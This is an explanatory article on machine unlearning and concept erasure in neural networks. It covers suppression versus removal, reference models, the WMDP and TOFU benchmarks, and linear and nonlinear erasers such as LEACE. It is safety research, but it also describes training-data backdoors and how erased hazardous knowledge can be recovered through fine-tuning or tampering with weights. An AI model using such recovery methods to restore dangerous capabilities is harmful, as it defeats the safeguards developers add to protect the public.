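# Erasing behaviours by editing representations, and whether erased capabilities stay erased

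## What does it mean to erase a behaviour from a neural network?

In machine learning, erasure is the attempt to make a neural network lose one specific thing it learned while keeping everything else. The idea grew out of European data protection rules, which let people demand that companies delete their personal data. Researchers began to ask how a company could comply after training a model on that data. Developers now also want to erase copyrighted books, social biases, the effects of sabotaged training data, and knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

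Erasing a behaviour from a neural network is difficult because the network does not store each fact as a separate entry, as a database does. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find a particular training example inside a finished model and delete it, because the individual numbers that make up the model have no readable meaning. Facts also share these numbers, so a change aimed at one fact can damage others.

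### Activations, weights and directions

A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and turns each one into a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next word. The weights are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next. An activation is the list of numbers a layer computes for one piece of input, so it changes with the input. This difference matters for erasure because a fact can be stored in the weights without showing up in the activations for a given question.

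Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction, which is a line in the space of activations along which the concept varies. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers (real layers produce thousands). The average activation is (5, 6) for sentences about women and (2, 2) for similar sentences about men. Subtracting the men's average from the women's gives (3, 4), an arrow of length 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To find how far an activation lies along this direction, we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and add the results. A new sentence with activation (4, 5) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The women's average scores 7.8 and the men's 2.8. If we put the cut-off halfway between them, at 5.3, we classify the new sentence as being about a woman.

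That rule is a linear probe. A probe is a small separate predictor trained to read a concept from activations, and this one is linear because it uses only a weighted sum and a cut-off. The same arithmetic suggests a way to erase the concept. Moving the women's average back 7.8 along the direction and the men's average back 2.8 puts both at the same point, (0.32, −0.24). Moving every activation back by its own score makes them all score zero, so this probe can no longer distinguish them, though a different kind of probe might still detect the concept.

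Real directions often come from a subtraction like this one. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave a model one sentence calling it a novice at some topic and another calling it an expert, then subtracted the expert activation from the novice one to get their direction.

### What developers want to erase

Sometimes the target is a concept, such as gender. A text embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a document for another program. If that program ranks job applications, a developer may want the embedding to carry no trace of the applicant's gender. Concept erasure transforms activations so that a stated class of predictors can no longer predict the concept from them. If the class is linear predictors, the goal is linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor of gender does better than a constant guess. This standard is unusually exact but narrow. Triantafillou,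 Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, note that the guarantee may hold only against the chosen class, and that meeting it does not require the weights to look like those of a network that never encountered the concept.

A behaviour is something the model does under certain conditions. Backdoors are the clearest case. Someone plants examples in the training data so that a particular phrase triggers a harmful response, while the model otherwise acts normally. The developer may not know the phrase, in which case asking ordinary questions won't reveal the backdoor before the erasure or show whether it is gone afterwards.

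Capabilities and bodies of knowledge, such as virology, are harder to define precisely, because a weapon-maker and a vaccine researcher need much of the same knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model that has lost a particular chemical synthesis route may be able to work it out again from harmless chemistry it was meant to keep. Even perfectly deleting a list of facts would therefore not guarantee that the model loses the capability, and the problem gets worse as models get better at reasoning.

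### Where developers can intervene

One option is to edit activations while the model runs. Steering adds a chosen vector to them, and directional ablation subtracts each activation's component along one direction, as in the example above. These edits can leave the stored weights unchanged, in which case anyone who has them can run the model without the edit.

Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model so that it acts as if it had not learned certain material. Developers can also intervene during training, most simply by keeping the material out of the training data. An output filter is a separate system that checks what a model is about to return and blocks some of it, without changing the model.

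The survey *SoK* (2025) sorts methods partly by where they act. Suppression can act on the input, the internal state or the output scores, while methods intended for removal change the weights. But a change to the weights does not necessarily go deeper than a change to activations, because further training can teach a model to stop giving an answer without destroying whatever produced it.

### Suppression, removal and the reference model

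Suppression stops a behaviour from appearing but leaves what produces it in the model. Removal eliminates what produces it, so the model needs about as much training to regain the behaviour as to learn it for the first time. A refusal, a wrong answer or a low exam score could result from either.

Removal and suppression differ in how much further training it takes to recover the erased behaviour. To test for this, testers compare the edited model with a reference model trained without the material in question. They fine-tune both models on that material (that is, train them a little further on it) under the same settings, and measure how fast each improves, a process called relearning. If the reference model needs 500 training steps to reach a given score and the edited model needs 20, the edited model had a head start, and the erasure was mostly suppression. If both need about 500, removal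 is the better explanation.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use this comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, where they call the model trained without the material an "oracle". They also show that comparing answers is not enough, because a model they tuned until its outputs nearly matched the oracle's still relearned the missing material much faster than the oracle did.

The usual mathematical definition of unlearning rests on the same standard. Write A(D) for the model that a training procedure A produces from a dataset D, and S for the data to forget. The reference is then A(D \ S), the result of training on everything except S. Because training involves chance, A(D \ S) is really a spread of possible models, and unlearning should produce nearly the same spread. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues quote, for every set R of possible weights,

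Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε and δ both at zero the two spreads are identical, and larger values allow more difference.

The result then depends on what goes into S. Triantafillou and colleagues imagine a training set of shapes with many circles and few stars. A model retrained without one of the stars and two of the circles fails on the missing star but still recognises the missing circles, because it learned about circles from the others. That is the correct result for someone who wants their own record deleted, but a failure for a developer who wants the model to know nothing about circles. The right reference for that developer is a model that never saw a circle. Triantafillou and colleagues would call the first job "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the second. Most papers use "unlearning"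 for both, which is one reason their results are hard to compare. Erasing dangerous knowledge is nearly always the second job, because the developer has some examples and wants the whole subject gone.

The reference model is the best standard available, but it has weaknesses. Training one costs as much as training the original, which is often too expensive for a large model. Some capabilities also have no identifiable source to leave out of the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, the ability to find outlines in an image, which could arise from almost any pictures. Finally, a reference model may still be able to produce things that were missing from its data. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model trained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman might still draw something very like him.

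Relearning speed is hard to interpret without a reference model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) object that there is no way to tell whether the number of steps needed to recover knowledge is small or large, and that some methods deliberately slow fine-tuning. They propose a definition based on information instead. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the resulting weights should be no different, apart from chance, than if it had been founded in 1949. In their notation, the mutual information between the weights and the answer, meaning how much one reveals about the other, is zero.

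Nobody can directly check whether unlearned facts are still in a model's weights, so Deeb and Roger use an indirect test. They take facts that can't be guessed from one another, apply unlearning to all of them, fine-tune the model on some and test it on the rest. Any test facts that the model recovers must still have been in the weights after unlearning. The test needs no reference model, but it depends on finding independent facts, which is easier for dates than for laboratory skills.

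Real edits can also fall between suppression and removal. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, describe a middle level at which the model's internal traces of the material have weakened but still allow partial recovery. Since edits vary in how hard it is to recover what they erased, it makes sense to treat suppression and removal as the two ends of a scale.

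### Forget sets, retain sets and two benchmarks

An unlearning experiment usually starts with a forget set, which contains the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which contains the data on which the model must still perform well. In privacy research, the two sets together make up the original training data. In safety research, they are more often samples collected to illustrate what to remove and what to keep, and the forget set may contain texts that were not in the training data. Researchers often use two benchmarks, one from each tradition.

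WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues reported 4,157 questions in their paper. The set that researchers now use is smaller, with about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, scored 65.5% on the biology questions before any unlearning. Researchers usually aim to lower a model's WMDP score to about 25% without changing its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects.

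The questions cover precursors, neighbouring topics and components of the dangerous material rather than the material itself, and the experts who wrote them removed anything sensitive. To check that these questions work as a substitute, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

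Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. The second claim holds up well. The first is sound for an unmodified model but less reliable after unlearning, when a score of 25%, the chance level, may mean only that the model has stopped picking the right letter. A score well below 25% would be even more suspicious, since a model can hardly avoid correct answers that reliably without retaining some knowledge of them. WMDP also comes with no reference model, so the score alone cannot show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

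TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids that problem by using invented facts. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024, *TOFU*) had GPT-4 make up 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, which amounts to 40, 200 or 400 questions (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*). Since the authors do not exist, the original model cannot have learned about them from other data. Researchers can therefore make a reference model with little compute, by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the remaining authors.

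TOFU's main measure, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with the reference model. For each forgotten question, it divides the average probability a model gives to several false answers by the probability it gives to a reworded true answer. A ratio well below 1 means the model still gives the true answer a much higher probability. A standard statistical test then checks whether the two models' ratios could have come from the same distribution, and its p-value is the score. A low p-value shows that the models differ. A high one is weaker evidence that they match, especially with only 40 questions, because the test can miss a real difference. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that a model that outputs gibberish can also score well, so they report general usefulness too.

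TOFU's larger limitation is that it covers only facts a model learned in a brief round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such facts may be easier to erase permanently than facts from the main training run, so a method intended for virology may work less well there than its TOFU results suggest. TOFU also doesn't cover erasing behaviours, or erasing a single fact about an author whom the model should otherwise remember.

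### Who is trying to get it back?

Whether erased material returns depends on what the person looking for it can do. Some testers can only type prompts and read the replies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that such testing is weak because no sample of prompts comes close to covering everything a person might ask, so the result depends heavily on the tester's skill at writing prompts.

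Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. The customer supplies examples, and the company does the training and keeps the weights on its servers. The model can relearn erased behaviours this way, but the company keeps some control. Li and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the company could apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before anyone uses the model.

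That control is lost once someone has the full weights. Anyone who has downloaded an open model or stolen a closed one can read its activations, train probes on them, alter or delete weights, and fine-tune for as long as they can pay for the computing.

Papers often call these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define grey-box differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* defines it as a partial view of the model's internals. For Shankar and colleagues, it can mean knowing only which family the model belongs to, or only that someone has applied unlearning to it. It is safer to ask what a tester could do than to rely on the labels.

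Testing a model with more access than the public will ever have can still be worthwhile. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) uses fine-tuning and similar attacks partly to learn how a model might hold up against prompts nobody has thought of yet.

The data a tester uses for fine-tuning matters as much as the tester's access to the model. Fine-tuning on the forget set puts the missing material back into the model, so only the speed of recovery, compared with a reference model's, is evidence of what was still there. Recovery after training on unrelated text is much stronger evidence that the material had not been fully removed.

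## How does linear concept erasure work, and what does it leave behind?

Linear concept erasure changes activations so that a linear probe can no longer predict a chosen concept from them, without changing the network's weights. The usual test assumes that someone has the edited activations and correct labels for some of them, and trains a new probe on these. Much of the evidence concerns gender, because researchers first used these methods to reduce bias in word vectors and job classifiers.

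Removing a concept is easy if nothing else has to be preserved, since setting every activation to zero would remove it. Erasure methods therefore differ mainly in how much other information they damage.

### Removing one probe at a time

Early attempts subtracted a direction that someone had picked by hand, such as the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed learning the directions from data instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats two steps:

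1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Subtract from each activation its component along the probe's direction, so that this probe's weighted sum is always zero.

A new probe may still find the concept along some other direction, so the loop continues until new probes do no better than guessing the most common label. Each round removes one dimension for a two-class concept. (A probe's nullspace is the set of activations for which its weighted sum is zero.)

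Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on GloVe, a collection of word vectors, using the 7,500 words that leaned most towards "he" and the 7,500 that leaned most towards "she". A linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions it removes, brought accuracy down to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions left it at 80.7%.

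The drawback was clearer in a second test, on 393,423 short biographies from the web. Ravfogel and colleagues fed each one to BERT, an early language model from Google, and trained a classifier to predict the person's profession from BERT's activations. After 300 rounds of INLP, the classifier's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The gap between men and women in how often it predicted the right profession roughly halved, from 0.184 to 0.095.

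Many of those rounds may have been unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that removes the direction between the two class averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the remaining word vectors less, although INLP did better on one test of gender associations.

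### The adversarial version

INLP finds the best probe, deletes its direction and starts again, but it never asks which single deletion would hurt all probes the most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, turned that question into a game between a linear predictor with weights θ and a projection P that may delete at most k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of the total loss when θ predicts each label from P·x.

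The predictor's weights are adjusted to lower the loss and the projection to raise it.

The problem is hard to optimise if P must be a projection, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore also allowed P to be such an average, and updated θ and P in turn, in small steps. They called this method relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE).

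They ran both methods on BERT's activations for the biographies, where always guessing the more common gender scores 53.5%.

| Edit to the activations | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| RLACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% |

Removing one direction chosen by RLACE erased gender as well as removing about a hundred with INLP, and it barely hurt performance on the main task. However, it did not make the classifier any fairer than INLP did. The gap between men and women fell from 0.145 to 0.109 with one RLACE direction and to 0.099 with a hundred INLP directions.

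Ravfogel and colleagues also trained BERT itself against an adversary, a second network that tried to predict gender. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was close to chance, but new adversaries trained afterwards predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. One predictor's failure is therefore weak evidence that others will fail too.

### Why equal averages are enough

Both methods search for directions by training probes. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the search with a formula. The formula is based on a theorem about linear guardedness, the condition that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess.

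"Better" here means a lower average loss, for any loss that is convex (bowl-shaped) in the prediction, such as squared error or the logistic loss used to train most probes. The theorem is that activations X linearly guard a concept Z exactly when every class has the same average activation, or equivalently, when X and Z have zero covariance. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

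Take a concept with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and let p be the share of examples labelled 1. Then

Cov(X, Z) = E[XZ] − E[X]·E[Z] = p·(E[X | Z = 1] − E[X]),

where E means the average. The covariance is zero exactly when class 1 has the same average as the whole dataset, and in that case class 0 must have it too.

If the two class averages are equal, a linear predictor has the same average output for both classes, because its average output over a class equals its output at the class average. For a convex loss, the average loss within each class is never lower than the loss at that average output (Jensen's inequality). A constant predictor that always returns the average output therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor.

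The other half of the proof starts with a logistic probe that makes the best constant guess. Its weights are all zero, and it predicts probability p for every input. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is E[(p − Z)X], which equals −Cov(X, Z). If the covariance is not zero, moving the weights slightly in its direction lowers the loss, so some linear predictor does better than the constant guess.

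Suppose an eraser replaces each activation x with Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector. If Σ_XZ is the covariance between X and Z before the edit, the covariance afterwards is PΣ_XZ. The edit therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0, which is easy to check. Many matrices meet this condition, and it doesn't limit what P does to other directions.

### Whiten, project, unwhiten

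LEACE uses the matrix that moves the activations least, measured by the average squared distance between the old and new activations. The derivation, which assumes for simplicity that the activations average to zero, has three steps.

First, whiten the activations, which means stretching and rotating them so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. The matrix that does this is W = Σ_XX^(−1/2), where Σ_XX is the covariance of X with itself. (If some directions never vary, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.)

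The next step is to rotate the whitened coordinates so that only the first few covary with Z. Each number in the original activation is a weighted sum of these coordinates, and an erased version must give the first few a weight of zero. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average squared change to each number is the sum of the squared changes to its weights. Changing only the weights that must be zero therefore keeps this average as small as possible.

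Finally, undo the whitening. For activations with any average, the whole map is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ Q W (x − E[X]),

where Q projects onto the part of whitened space that covaries with Z.

The proof solves for each output number separately, so weighting some numbers more heavily than others would not change the answer. *LEACE* shows that the same map is best for every distance that comes from an inner product, including ordinary distance. "Least change" refers only to the distance between the original and edited activations. LEACE uses no information about how later layers use the activations, so a small edit could still greatly affect the model's behaviour.

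If the activations already vary equally in every direction, whitening doesn't change any directions, so LEACE reduces to directional ablation applied to each activation's difference from the average.

### A worked example

In this example, the labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and each activation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The average activation is (1, 0) for label +1 and (−1, 0) for label −1. Within each class, x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8.

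The concept shifts only x₁, so Σ_XZ = (1, 0). The distance between the class averages adds 1 to the overall variance of x₁, which gives

Σ_XX = [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

Whitening turns the concept's direction (1, 0) into roughly (0.80, −0.30). LEACE removes the component along that direction and unwhitens the rest. With a single concept direction c = Σ_XZ, the square roots cancel and the map becomes

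Px = x − c · (cᵀ Σ_XX⁻¹ x) / (cᵀ Σ_XX⁻¹ c).

Here cᵀΣ_XX⁻¹ is (1, −0.8)/1.36 and the denominator is 1/1.36, so the fraction equals x₁ − 0.8x₂. Subtracting it from x₁ changes (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₂, x₂). For example, the activation (3, 1) becomes (0.8, 1). Both class averages move to (0, 0), so the concept is linearly guarded.

The average squared change under LEACE is E[(x₁ − 0.8x₂)²] = 2 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 1.36. Setting x₁ to zero also erases the concept, but the average squared change is then E[x₁²] = 2.00. LEACE changes less because it replaces x₁ with 0.8x₂, the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂. The concept stays erased because x₂ has the same average in both classes.

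INLP would do much worse here. A least-squares probe points along (1, −0.8), the direction that best separates the classes given the correlation. Removing that direction leaves the class averages at about ±(0.39, 0.49), and a second probe would find this remaining difference. Removing the second direction as well would leave nothing of the representation.

If the correct label of each activation were known, the edit could be smaller. Subtracting (1, 0) from the positive class and (−1, 0) from the negative class moves each activation by only 1.00. *LEACE* also describes this version, which needs a label for every new input, but a running system rarely has those labels.

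LEACE was the only method in the paper's comparison that reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from BERT's activations on biographies to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close but took about a hundred times as long. With LEACE, profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier after the erasure raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, so linear guardedness does not guarantee equal treatment.

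The difference between LEACE and INLP was larger for a concept with many classes. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and probes could still beat guessing. The extra damage also changed where BERT seemed to rely most on parts of speech. INLP hurt its word predictions most at layer 6, whereas LEACE hurt them most at layer 11.

### What nonlinear predictors can still read

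Two classes can have the same average and still be distinguishable. Suppose a layer produces one number, which is equally likely to be −1 or 1 for the first class and equally likely to be −3 or 3 for the second. Both classes average zero, so the number's covariance with the concept is zero and LEACE changes nothing. Squaring the number gives 1 for the first class and 9 for the second, which separates them perfectly.

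The same example shows why the definition uses loss rather than accuracy. A logistic probe trained on this number would make the same prediction for every input, as the theorem requires. But a linear rule that assigns every value above 2 to the second class would be right 75% of the time.

Experiments have repeatedly found this kind of leftover information. After the 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe, a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, though another nonlinear classifier did no better than guessing. After RLACE, both kinds of classifier exceeded 90% accuracy. The INLP and RLACE papers recommend passing the erased activations only to linear predictors, such as a network's last layer.

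More recent image models show the same pattern. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four of them, using 85 pairs of attributes from a collection of face photographs. It scored predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random example with the attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After erasure, linear predictors averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on new photographs, depending on the model, while small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

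*LEACE* partly defends linear methods by citing research that found networks store many features along lines or flat subspaces, so nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary for changing what a network does. That may hold for some concepts, but the layers after an edit are nonlinear. Two ordinary artificial neurons can compute a number's absolute value, which would make the averages in the −1, 1, −3, 3 example differ again.

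### Leakage within groups

A concept that is hidden across a whole dataset can still be readable within part of it. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender might be hidden across all biographies but recoverable within the biographies of nurses alone. In their classification experiments, they therefore trained each INLP probe on one randomly chosen class of the main task, such as a single profession.

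He and colleagues proved that the problem is more fundamental when the concept is associated with the task. Suppose 80% of people with some attribute have a disease, compared with 20% of people without it, and a linear score for the disease averages 1 for sick people and 0 for healthy people, whatever their attribute. The score then averages 0.8 for people with the attribute and 0.2 for people without it, so it gives some information about the attribute, but no more than the disease itself does.

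Linear guardedness requires those two averages to be equal. One way to make them equal is to lower the score of everyone with the attribute by 0.6. But then, among the sick, people with the attribute score 0.6 lower than people without it, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can infer the attribute from the score. He and colleagues show that if task and concept are associated, no set of activations can be linearly guarded both overall and within every task group unless it loses its linear information about the task.

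They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

LEACE hid much of the diagnosis from linear detectors but left a good deal of information about the tube in the activations. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a predictor of the tube still scored 0.771 after erasure, down from 0.870. This is easy to miss when all patients are scored together, because the best predictor from the activations alone then scored 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone gives. A linear detector of collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a small neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

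He and colleagues suggest a variant, TC-LEACE, that removes the concept's linear signal within each task group but leaves whatever the task itself reveals about the concept. With it, the linear detector scored 0.865, and leakage among patients with the same diagnosis was 0.767, about the same as after LEACE. The variant needs enough examples of every combination of task and concept, and here only about a hundred images per fitting set showed a tube without a collapsed lung. It also helped mainly when task and concept were strongly associated. Across all 85 pairs of face attributes, its benefit to the task was not statistically significant in the planned test.

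### Other data and other layers

The theorem holds exactly only for the data used to compute the averages and covariances. New data have slightly different averages, so linear predictors scored a little above 0.5 on the new photographs. The error grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of fitting examples. If a linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, that shows only that the erasure was computed correctly.

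This analysis assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old. If they don't, the difference between classes may point in another direction. For example, an eraser fitted on biographies isn't guaranteed to work on emails.

A similar problem arises across layers, because an edit at one layer changes the input to every later layer. Erasers fitted separately on the original model may therefore fail when applied together. *LEACE* describes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which fits the erasers in order. It erases the concept at the first layer, runs the edited activations through to the second, fits a new eraser there, and repeats this for each later layer.

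Erasing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B, a language model from 2023, raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing as many random directions as the concept occupied left the error at 0.69. An older method that skips the whitening step raised it to 3.24. The model used part-of-speech information, but the older method would have exaggerated how much.

### When two directions overlap

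Erasing one direction while keeping another gets harder as the two come closer together. Let u and v be directions of length 1, with cosine ρ between them, and let P be a linear map that keeps u and deletes v. The vector u − ρv has length √(1 − ρ²). Since Pv is zero, P turns this vector into u, which has length 1. So P must stretch at least one vector by a factor of

1/√(1 − ρ²).

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) state this bound in *Hidden, Not Deleted* and note that some map always achieves it. The factor is about 2.3 when the cosine is 0.9 and 7.1 when it is 0.99. When the two directions lie on the same line, no linear map can separate them.

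The worked example meets the bound exactly. LEACE deletes (1, 0) and leaves (0.8, 1) unchanged. The cosine between these vectors is about 0.62, so the bound is a factor of 1.28. LEACE stretches (0, 1) into (0.8, 1), which has length 1.28.

Samanta and colleagues point out that the bound does not contradict LEACE, which was never guaranteed to preserve every other feature. The bound does explain why, in early concept scrubbing experiments, LEACE made activations at some layers grow until the computation broke down. Blending LEACE's matrix with one that cannot stretch any vector fixed this. Both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero, so any blend does too, and the erasure guarantee still holds.

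### Protecting the task

LEACE keeps activations close to their original values, but the small change it makes may remove information that a task needs. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, called SPLICE in an earlier version. Like LEACE, SPLINCE makes the covariance between the activations and the concept zero, but it also leaves the covariance between the activations and the task labels unchanged. Among the maps that meet both conditions, it uses the one that changes the activations least.

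Suppose that, in the worked example, the task labels covary with the activations along (1, 1). LEACE sends (1, 1) to (0.8, 1). SPLINCE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), which leaves (1, 1) unchanged. The average squared change rises from 1.36 with LEACE to 1.40 with SPLINCE.

Retraining a linear classifier without regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights, makes this protection useless. In the example, both edits leave only the value of x₂, written as (0.8x₂, x₂) or (x₂, x₂), and a classifier retrained from scratch can make up for the difference in scale. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions after such retraining. SPLINCE can help only if the later layers stay frozen or are retrained with the penalty.

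Language models usually fall into the frozen category. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models unfinished sentences about people with various jobs and measured the odds that the next word would be "he" rather than "she". They wanted to remove the effect of stereotypes (such as that plumbers are men) and keep the effect of facts (such as that a waitress is a woman). In Llama 2 7B, before erasure, one extra point on the stereotype scale multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59, where 1 would mean no effect. LEACE cut this to 0.85 and SPLINCE to 0.79.

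The factual effect was 15.71 before erasure, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE. In Llama 3 8B, it was 19.02 before erasure, 7.68 after LEACE and 13.43 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE kept more of the factual signal than LEACE in every model tested, but in two of the three it raised the effect above its starting value, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve behaviour. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE can distort activations more than LEACE does and sometimes fails in middle layers.

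SPLINCE also allows leakage within groups. It deliberately keeps the linear task signal, so the proof by He and colleagues implies that some of the concept must remain readable among people with the same task label whenever the concept and the label are associated.

Another approach is to reduce interference between the task and the concept before erasing the concept. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) train a transformation to do this, then apply an existing eraser. This raised accuracy on the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 points across their datasets and erasers, with a similar level of leakage. The transformation requires extra training, so the method is less simple than LEACE.

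### Erasing nonlinear traces

The obvious way to counter nonlinear predictors is nonlinear erasure. An early version, *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), extends RLACE's game with a kernel, a measure of similarity that stands in for a large set of nonlinear features, and erases the concept linearly among those features. But the protection depends on the kernel, and *LEACE* notes that such erasers did not carry over well from one kernel to another. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain that this is because erasing linearly among a fixed set of features stops only predictors that are linear in those features, so a predictor that combines them nonlinearly can still succeed.

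Their own method, Obliviator, aims for full statistical independence between activations and concept. It measures dependence with a score called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. For n examples, the estimate is

(1/n²) · trace(K H L H).

K lists how similar each pair of activations is, L lists how similar their concept labels are, and H subtracts the averages. The score is high when examples with similar activations also tend to have similar labels. With a rich enough kernel, the score's true value is zero only if activations and concept are independent, so that no predictor, linear or not, could do better than guessing.

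No formula gives the best eraser for this score, so Obliviator works in rounds. In each round, it trains a small network to reduce dependence on the concept while preserving dependence on the task and the original activations. It then rearranges the result so that the remaining task information is easier to preserve in the next round. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator kept more task accuracy than earlier nonlinear methods at every level of erasure, and that it lost less accuracy on activations from more capable language models. A finite sample gives only an estimate of dependence, so a low score does not provide the kind of guarantee that LEACE's formula provides for its fitting data.

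Strong nonlinear erasure can make activations less useful for other tasks. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) introduces LEOPARD, which is designed to make the whole distribution of activations match across classes, and compares it with two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM. The earlier methods erased gender thoroughly, but the activations lost much of their usefulness. LEOPARD lets the user choose how many dimensions to keep. Past a certain point, removing more dimensions barely improved erasure and considerably reduced task performance.

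Some of this loss is unavoidable. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the erased activations and the concept, and derives an upper limit on how much information about the original activations can survive it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) shows which information is lost in an experiment with known underlying factors. As one factor became more dependent on the concept, an eraser kept leakage of the concept at chance level, but that factor became steadily harder to recover. Factors unrelated to the concept survived almost perfectly.

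Even perfect independence between the activations and the concept protects only against someone who has only the activations. He et al. give a minimal example with two fair coin flips, one for the task and one for the concept. The erased activation is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. The activation alone gives no information about the concept flip, but anyone who also knows the task flip can work out the concept flip with certainty.

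*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept without destroying useful information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the concept could be encrypted, and an eraser would have to decrypt it before removing it. Ordinary networks may never contain a concept so well hidden, and Obliviator's results suggest that erasers can work well against the nonlinear predictors researchers usually try.

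## Can a behaviour be switched off by editing activations while the model runs?

LEACE and similar methods prevent a separate predictor from detecting a concept in a model's activations. To stop a language model from doing something, a developer needs an edit that changes the model's later computation. The developer can delete a direction from the activations, push activations along it, or change the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in them. These edits can reduce a behaviour sharply, but they often leave some of it, and most of the mechanism that produces it remains in the weights.

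### Finding a direction and removing it

A developer can find a direction for a behaviour by subtracting averages, as in the earlier gender example, using prompts on which the model shows the behaviour and prompts on which it doesn't. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, directional ablation replaces each activation h with

h' = h − (h·v)v.

Here h·v is the activation's score along v, which the edit brings to zero.

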